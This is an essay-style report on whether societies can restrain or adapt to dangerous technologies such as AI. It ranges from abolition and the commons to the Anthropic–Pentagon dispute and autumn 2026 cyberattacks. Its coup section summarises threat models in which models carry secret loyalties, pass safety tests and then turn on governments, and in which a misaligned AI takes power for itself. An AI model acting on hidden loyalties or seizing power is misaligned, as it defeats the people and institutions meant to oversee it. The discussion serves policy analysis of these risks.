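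Other statisticians have looked for the moment when war changed, with mixed results. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports that a test by Spagat and van Weezel found a difference in the size of large wars before and after the middle of the century, but only for some definitions of a large war. Hjort's test identified 1965 as the most likely turning point. The answer also depends on what people count. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) asks whether to count all wars or wars per country, since the number of countries has grown, and points out that the standard data set omits several wars since 1945.

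Reiter ended hopefully, noting that apart from the undeclared fighting between Russia and Ukraine, the world had gone seventeen years without a war between states. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and according to the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2022), Pinker conceded that it had "brutally halted" the Long Peace. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most in its data, which begin in 1946. Organised violence killed around 244,600 people that year, or about 3 in every 100,000. That is still a small fraction of the rate that GiveWell calculated for the twentieth century's four worst episodes, but one very large war would raise it sharply. For AI, the possible size of the worst case matters more than the toll in an average year, and Pinker and his critics have similar views on that.

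### The abolition of slavery

Britain's abolition of slavery is the strongest evidence that people will sometimes end a harm that profits them. In the 1790s British ships carried more than 30,000 Africans a year across the Atlantic, and sugar planters were among the richest men in Britain. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to free about 800,000 enslaved people in most of the empire. The freed people received no compensation, while their owners received £20 million, around 40% of the government's annual spending.

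Historians disagree about why Britain abolished the slave trade. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were in decline and that slavery no longer served British capitalism. If so, abolition was less of a sacrifice than it looked. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. Many historians now accept Drescher's evidence on that point and look for a political explanation.

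A mass campaign is part of the explanation. In 1792 some 390,000 people, few of whom could vote, signed petitions against the slave trade. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that after Britain lost its American colonies, opposing slavery also became a way to restore the country's good name. Enslaved people also fought for their freedom. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 joined a revolt at the end of 1831, which persuaded many in London that slavery would end by rebellion if Parliament didn't end it by law.

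Slavery ended even though it was profitable, but only long after people had begun to organise against it. The main British campaign was founded in 1787, and Parliament didn't pass the abolition act until 1833. The United States ended slavery only through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and Brazil kept it until 1888. People may not have decades to campaign against harms from AI. The people who ended slavery also had some leverage. Planters depended on enslaved workers who could burn the cane or run away, and British politicians depended on a public that could riot, boycott sugar and eventually vote them out.

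### Power without cooperation

Rulers have always needed other people's help, and sometimes those people refuse. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants wouldn't carry out his orders, workers across Germany went on strike, and he fled after four days. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

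Human refusal is an unreliable protection. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men at Józefów, in occupied Poland, that they could opt out of shooting the town's Jews. About a dozen of nearly 500 did so at once, according to the historian Christopher Browning. But even a ruler who can count on most of his men has to worry that the rest might leak his plans or turn their guns on him, and a workforce of obedient machines would remove that worry.

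*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every safety test and then turned on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable system for themselves and use its skill in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain enough strength to take over.

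Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share access to their strongest systems so that no small group has exclusive access. They want governments to limit their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would make it harder for a secret loyalty built in by one company to spread through a whole army.

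A sudden AI coup is unlikely for now, because a general who wants to occupy a capital still needs soldiers, and no army has robots that could replace them. The need for soldiers is less of a safeguard against a leader who already commands the police and wants to find his opponents, since AI can already do much of the work of the analysts and informers he would need. Rivalry between AI companies also offers some protection, because the strongest public models are almost equally capable and a plotter's opponents would have good AI too. That protection would weaken if one company got far ahead with an unreleased model.

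A coup might also fail to deliver power to the person who attempted it. A commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that a plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If the AI were misaligned, it could take the power for itself. That risk should make a careful plotter hesitate, but it wouldn't protect anyone else if he went ahead.

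People could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) starts from the fact that governments and companies have so far needed people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. That need gives a state a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself, as some oil-rich governments have done.

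The effects would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from automation could lobby for laws that favoured more of it, and AI systems that wrote most of the news could make this seem natural. Any company that insisted on keeping people in charge would be slower than its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe even without a dramatic leap in AI or an openly hostile system. They propose using regulation and international coordination to limit the growth of AI's influence and strengthen human influence, and they say the necessary measures will require new fundamental research.

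*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios combine steady technical progress with a gradual loss of human power. That combination is questionable, because people losing their livelihoods may resist by voting or rioting long before they become powerless. Oil states also differ. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that citizens can keep control of a state that no longer depends heavily on their labour if they have strong institutions before the money arrives. But AI might do the work of police, judges and civil servants, which oil never did in Norway.

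### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, raised the question of who should be able to refuse a government that wants to use AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. When the two sides negotiated over further use of Anthropic's Claude models, the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Common Dreams quoted the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of operational decisions.

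In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive gave a different reason for each exception (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He noted that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He thought current AI was too unreliable to run them, though they might one day prove vital to national defence.

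President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went well beyond finding another supplier. They designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's evidence for these actions "slim". In August it found one of the two designations unlawful.

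On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had enough grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

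In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

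The Pentagon's position has a serious case behind it. An army that relies on a system in battle has to know that the supplier won't restrict it at a critical moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised the California court for giving this uncertainty too little weight. Voters can also remove a president but not the head of a company. OpenAI argued in June that elected governments should decide the pace and rules of AI development, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anyone who fears an AI-enabled coup should be uneasy that a handful of executives can decide what a country's army may do, however good their intentions are now.

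Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was free to choose other contractors. He disagreed about whether the law is a sufficient limit. "All lawful purposes" is a strong safeguard where the law is strong, but governments committed many of the worst acts in history legally, under laws they had written. A supplier that can decline certain work is a small check on that, like a civil servant who refuses an order.

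The check was indeed small. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks for lawful operational use. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers to protect against secret loyalties, but this also means that no single company's refusal can stop a government from getting what it wants. Fudan University is more sceptical of Anthropic's motives and treats the company's two exceptions as part of a safety image that helps it in the market. But Anthropic said that the government's restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

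Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI to watch Americans or to choose whom to kill. Congress could settle both questions by statute. Any limits it set would bind every supplier and have the democratic authority that a company's contract lacks.

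## The view that humanity can hold back

Limits on what an army may do with AI would achieve little if someone else were bound to build and use the same systems. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) describes competitors in fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI repeatedly reasoning that "someone else will beat us to it". People who think humanity can hold back accept that this is sometimes true, but argue that it is often false and that people act on it without checking.

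Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they believed Germany would get the atomic bomb first. But the German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany never built the factories to make one. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else carried on. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 copied an American design that Soviet spies had stolen, so the American project helped a rival to get the bomb.

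### Not developing, delaying and not using

Countries can decline to build a technology, delay it, or build it and not use it. The United States never developed the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, one of many abandoned projects that the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives vaccines against strep A bacteria as an example of delay. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, though strep A was killing about half a million people a year. The nuclear powers have built tens of thousands of warheads but have not used one in war since 1945.

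The claim that someone will build a technology anyway is only about development. Even where it is true, the owners may choose not to use the technology, and a delay may give everyone time to prepare.

With AI, though, holding back from developing a dangerous system may be much easier than holding back from using one that already exists. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A trained model is also easy to copy, so a government that trained a dangerous one and then deleted it might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remained.

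### Technologies that people gave up

Maas's list includes radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Many people at the time thought these were inevitable. A wider survey, which Maas described as unfinished, had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed further analysis.

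Technologies go unused for many reasons, so a long list of unused technologies doesn't measure restraint. Weavers went thousands of years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it before 1733. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the cars' batteries also gave them a short range. He accepts that some technologies were cancelled because of high costs or doubts about feasibility, and others because of bureaucratic infighting. He finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases.

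Maas also thinks historians undercount restraint. People remember the weapons that were built, but a weapon that was never built may appear only in a footnote, and those who do come across it tend to assume it would never have worked. He may be right, but calculating how often restraint succeeds would require a list of all the technologies that were both feasible and tempting, and no such list exists.

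Grace's examples are more useful here because she looks for valuable technologies that people slowed down out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or genetic alteration, though she thinks either could make a country more competitive. Many European states have agreed by treaty to ban human cloning and heritable genetic changes, but no binding treaty covers the whole world.

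Grace also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans. If work on a drug as valuable as penicillin was delayed for eleven years when nobody was trying to stop it, deliberate obstacles might delay other technologies considerably. AI is harder to delay because investors already know how much money it can make.

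### Is technology inevitable?

Strong technological determinism is the idea that technology develops along a fixed path whatever people decide. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply it to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs there.

Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole civilisations converge too. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they met a society that had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet it also had irrigated fields, currency and a professional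 army.

The Mechanize founders think nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the attempt collapsed within five years. The founders conclude that nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and they expect AI to offer such advantages in almost every part of the economy. They don't count human cloning as a counterexample because it would take decades or centuries to give a country an edge.

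But Bell and Gray both wanted to make a telephone, and nobody was trying to stop them. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that if one inventor gives up, another will soon make the same thing. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when governments forbid the work, or when most of the people able to do it don't want to.

Drago, who co-founded an AI company with a different aim, challenges the evidence from civilisations in *Technocalvinism*. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though they had good roads. Drago also objects that the theory can't be tested, because determinists say a technology's advantages made it inevitable if people develop it, but can't have been decisive if people give it up. To make the theory testable, determinists would need to say in advance which technologies are decisive, and then see whether anyone gives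 one up.

Some determinists set aside ancient societies as too unlike modern ones. *No True Scotland* replies that nobody has found a principled way to decide which civilisations count. This is a fair objection to ignoring ancient societies altogether, but AI companies, unlike the Aztecs, face rivals who can copy a new machine within months. So determinism may be closer to the truth for AI than for the wheel.

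*Are Technologies Inevitable?*, by Clancy, defends a more moderate position, that policy can do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but the major ones will probably arrive eventually. The Mechanize founders accept that delay and regulation may be possible, but reject the idea that humanity could forgo a transformative technology entirely. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about how long a delay could last and whether it would be worthwhile.

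### What a delay is worth

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Suppose an invention has a 70% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 30% chance of being dangerous and doing irreversible damage of 20. Going ahead at once is worth 7 − 6, or 1, on average. If waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 9 but reveal whether the invention is safe, then waiting is worth 70% of 9, or 6.3, on average. If the wait reveals nothing, going ahead afterwards is worth 6.3 − 6, or 0.3, which is less than going ahead at once.

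The value of a pause in AI therefore depends on what people learn during it. *Technology Speed Limits* argues that, in hindsight, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught researchers much about the benefits and dangers. Grace expects a pause to bring other changes too. Governments change, and alarming evidence can shift public opinion within weeks, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

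A delay is worth less if a rival carries on, but Grace argues that racing may be a mistake even then. In one of her models, two developers divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each one's safety work also makes the other's AI safer. If your rival puts everything into speed, you have a 50% chance of building the first advanced AI if you do the same, and no chance if you put everything into safety. An AI that doesn't share human goals has a 7% chance of causing catastrophe, and your rival is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a safe one. With the other numbers Grace chose, your best choice is still to work only on safety, because you are better off if your rival builds the first advanced AI with half your safety work than if you build it with none.

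Grace calls her models flawed and stresses that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. The answer here depends on the rival using safety research it didn't pay for. A company might well use that research if it also made its products more reliable, but might not if the precautions slowed it down.

### Commons without a ruler

If several parties must hold back together, Hardin's solution was a government that could compel them. Elinor Ostrom found another. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves, some successfully for centuries and others not. The ones that lasted tended to share these features:

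1. Clear limits on what the resource includes and who may use it.
2. Rules that suit local conditions.
3. A say in the rules for most of the people who must follow them.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties that start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities that let users make their own rules.
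8. For large resources, small groups organised within larger ones.

One of her cases was almost exactly Hardin's pasture. The villagers of Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, share a high summer meadow. In 1483 the villagers signed articles setting up an association to manage it, and they barred outsiders who bought land in the village from using the meadow. Under a rule of 1517, no one may send more cows to the meadow than he can feed over the winter. Since each family's winter hay comes from its own fields, the rule limits the herd without anyone having to calculate how much grass the meadow can grow. The rule is also easy to check, because officials count the cows as they go up, and each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on the count. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for them.

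Ostrom chose cases she could learn from, so they don't show how often communities succeed. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found that her principles held up well.

Some of them would suit AI. Few companies can train frontier models, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so for now it is fairly clear whose agreement matters. The companies also operate in states with courts and regulators, but no court can force the United States or China to accept its judgment. And companies may not be free to make their own rules, because competition law can treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel.

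Monitoring is also harder, because a government can't easily see what a rival is training in its data centres, whereas a villager can see an extra cow on the meadow. Small first penalties work in Törbel because one extra cow does little damage. They would be useless against a company whose first offence was releasing a dangerous model that nobody could recall. Most of the people an AI disaster would harm also have no direct say in the rules.

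Ostrom did not expect village methods to work unchanged for the whole world. In a 1999 article in *Science*, she and four colleagues pointed out that global agreements involve more people with less in common, that change was accelerating, and that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Humanity also has only one planet to experiment on, so it cannot correct bad rules by learning from neighbours, as villages could.

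### Shared catastrophe in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people cooperate when failure would hurt all of them. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in Germany into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and everyone could see what the others had given. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they hadn't contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

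A player who gives €2 every round ends with €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each player ends with an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. So reaching the target is better at 90%, no better at 50% and worse at 10%.

| Risk of losing everything | Average result if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
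| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% risk therefore don't show that the players were foolish. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because those groups had a strong incentive to succeed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most of the groups that failed missed the target by only a small margin. That is the worst way to fail, because the players have given up much of their money and will probably lose the rest. With ten groups at each risk level, the gap between five successes and one could be luck, but contributions were also higher when the risk was high.

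The players in that experiment couldn't talk to one another. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used a later game of the same kind and found that groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations. Committed free riders ignored what others shared, but the more cooperative players were more willing to make up for them.

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested whether it matters if people know where the danger begins. They put students into groups of ten and gave each student €20 in savings and €11 to spend on chips. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. Unless the group bought enough chips, everyone lost €15. Players could propose a group target and make pledges before buying, but the pledges were not binding.

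In some groups the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. If the other nine have bought their share, the last player can spend €6 to save €15, so this is an assurance game, in which each player gains by cooperating as long as the others do. Most of these groups avoided the loss. Players cooperated about as well when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

Other groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Once a group has 100 chips, each extra one reduces the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. A chip costs €1, but the player who buys it gains only 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and the usual 5, while the group as a whole gains €2. The uncertainty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. Groups still agreed on targets, but their members bought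 far too few chips to meet them. In a further experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups often succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough.

The second experiment is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Barnett writes that it may be impossible to tell when governments will lose the ability to restrain AI.

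Experiments with students playing for a few euros can show that a common danger doesn't guarantee cooperation. By changing one rule and keeping the others the same, experimenters can also learn whether that rule makes people cooperate more or less. But the results can't be used to estimate how likely governments are to cooperate. Governments have advisers, years to negotiate and ways to punish a partner that cheats, all of which the players lacked. They also have voters and generals who may want different things, and they can break promises in secret. The students in both experiments started with equal sums and accepted the odds the experimenters gave them. The United States and China don't agree on the odds of an AI catastrophe, and the country that is behind has more to gain from catching up.

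### What holding back would require

Grace thinks people can act alike without signing a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everyone knows it would do them no good. If AI were so dangerous that building it would be bad even for the builder, spreading that knowledge could do much to stop people from building it, and public disapproval could restrain some who weren't convinced. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most important leaders of AI companies would slow progress considerably, though she says she has little evidence for this. Her comparison works only if those leaders think the danger is large. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and expects to become very rich will not think that building AI is bad for them.

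Writing for Verfassungsblog, Maas identified conditions that seem to have helped people give up technologies: development was slow and its reward uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way; a single institution controlled the work and could cancel it; or the public strongly disliked the idea. He judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI even before AI companies found a great deal to sell during development. He therefore treats restraint as a backup to have ready if AI proves too dangerous to continue.

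Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that a clear danger line would also help. Barnett's plan would set a legal limit by banning training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Everyone would know what they had promised, but the limit would not recreate the incentive in the experiment, where crossing the known threshold brought disaster. A company that went slightly over the legal limit might suffer no harm, so governments would have to impose a penalty.

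They would also have to be ready in time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 1,200 in four years, and far more people could build it. Barnett recommends that governments act now to keep restraint possible, even if they see no reason for it yet. Bess thinks the best way to control such technologies is to build global cooperation gradually over the next century, though he accepts that humanity may lack the vision or the will.

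## The view that society can adapt instead

Governments may not agree on limits in time, but some people think safety doesn't depend on that. They expect developers to keep improving AI while everyone else adapts, as people did with electricity and cars, by fixing problems as they appear and making society less vulnerable.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will spread over decades, which gives institutions time to respond. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

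This view depends on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Hospitals can't reorganise their wards as quickly as laboratories can release better models. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, which required new buildings, new ways of managing and differently trained workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because it was too dangerous to let them learn by trial and error on the road.

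Since the argument concerns the use of AI, it could hold even if AI itself improved very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and named the adoption rate as something to watch. That rate may now be rising, which would count against their argument. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects more generally that gradual early effects don't prove AI will follow the path of earlier technologies, because a process that later accelerates can also start slowly.

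### How adaptation would work

Suppose a few hospitals let an AI prescribe drugs, and at one of them it misses a dangerous interaction and a patient dies. The family sues, and the hospital and the AI's maker have to pay. Insurers, who would pay much of any future claim, charge more to hospitals that let the AI prescribe unchecked. A regulator studies the case and sets a standard, and another company sells software that catches this kind of error. By the time most hospitals adopt AI prescribing, it is safer than it was in the first few.

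Narayanan and Kapoor think this process can also stop companies from competing by cutting corners. Companies compete this way when others bear the consequences of poor safety, and they stop when regulation makes them bear those consequences themselves. Among developers of self-driving cars, Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, partly because it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to Waymo's success, though a handful of companies is too few to prove it.

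Cars in general provide a much longer record. In 1921 about 13,000 people died on American roads, or 24 for every 100 million miles driven. Courts had already begun to hold manufacturers responsible. In 1916 New York's highest court ruled against Buick after a defective wheel caused a car to collapse, although the driver had bought it from a dealer. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927. States introduced driving tests, and engineers built better roads. By 1966 the death rate had fallen to 5.5, but people drove so much more that about 51,000 died that year.

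Congress then empowered the federal government to set vehicle safety standards. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, and airbags about thirty years later. In 2023 about 41,000 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.3 per 100 million miles. At the 1921 rate, the same amount of driving would have killed about 780,000. Better emergency medicine and safer roads account for some of the improvement, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012.

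So adaptation can make a dangerous technology much safer without anyone halting its development. But it can also be slow, and many people can be harmed in the meantime. More than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads before Congress passed auto safety laws in 1966.

### The case against restricting AI

Many supporters of adaptation also think that restricting AI would fail or do harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, calls global control of AI unwise and unlikely to work. He argues that many countries would refuse to join, and that no major power will give up advanced algorithms while its adversaries pursue them, openly or in secret. He also argues that measures against one existential risk can create another, such as war. A worldwide ban, for example, might have to be enforced against a nuclear power that rejected it.

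Thierer accepts that treaties can help address some malicious uses of AI, but he puts more trust in constant communication between countries, companies and professional bodies, and in "soft law", meaning informal rules and norms. He also wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. His case is stronger against a country disarming alone than against a mutual agreement with inspections.

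Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in a few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. Concentration also creates a single point of failure. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a model that everyone relied on could be just as useful to attackers.

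Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put most defences where attacks happen. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but a mail filter can detect suspicious patterns and a browser can block a fake banking site. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general aim resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. This includes preparing for harm before it happens.

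### The missing quadrant

By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani, and their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation, such as regulation, professional norms and slow-moving organisations.

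Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take seriously both AI's power and the obstacles that slow its effects. AI may discover drugs quickly, for instance, while clinical trials still take years, and they want to ask how trials could become faster and more efficient. Many heads of AI companies see only the power, and expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle. Some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people see the obstacles but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and try to shield them from change.

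In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions, but in the 2026 article Kapoor and colleagues expect adaptation to require "dramatic institutional change". They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in the group's first tests. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become the goal.

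These changes bring them closer to people who favour restraint, but also make their position harder to defend. If courts, regulators and public services need serious reform before they can manage AI, its slow adoption gives society enough time only if reform happens faster. Reform can be slow. The United States set its first federal safety standards for cars more than half a century after mass production began.

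### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why such reforms are so hard to time. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

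The difficulty of predicting harms is a reason to adapt as they appear, because rules written too early may target the wrong problems. But adaptation works better when a new part or rule can remove the harm than when the harm comes from dependence on the technology. By 1966 Congress could require seat belts, but it couldn't easily reverse decades of building suburbs where people needed a car to buy food. Similarly, a tax office that has dismissed its human assessors can install a safer AI, but it can't quickly go back to working without one.

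Some harms are also hard to trace to a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss social media as a case where market pressure arguably failed and regulators were slow. Investigators can examine a crashed car for a broken brake, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Without clear evidence of cause, victims struggle to win lawsuits and insurers can't set sensible premiums.

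Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose fits this well, including early-warning systems, mandatory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and AI systems whose actions people can undo. But they also cautiously support open model releases, which cannot be reversed. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than the two expect, but that would not remove the copies already downloaded.

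Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic about timing. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, they argue that people find destructive uses for a new technology before constructive ones because destroying is easier than building. They think each invention therefore brings a dangerous period until laws and customs catch up, and that society can no longer reliably absorb these shocks.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

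Hacking is a hard test of adaptation because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Safety then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful, because programs that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders use them routinely. They also recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

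On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding many more flaws, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* reported that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

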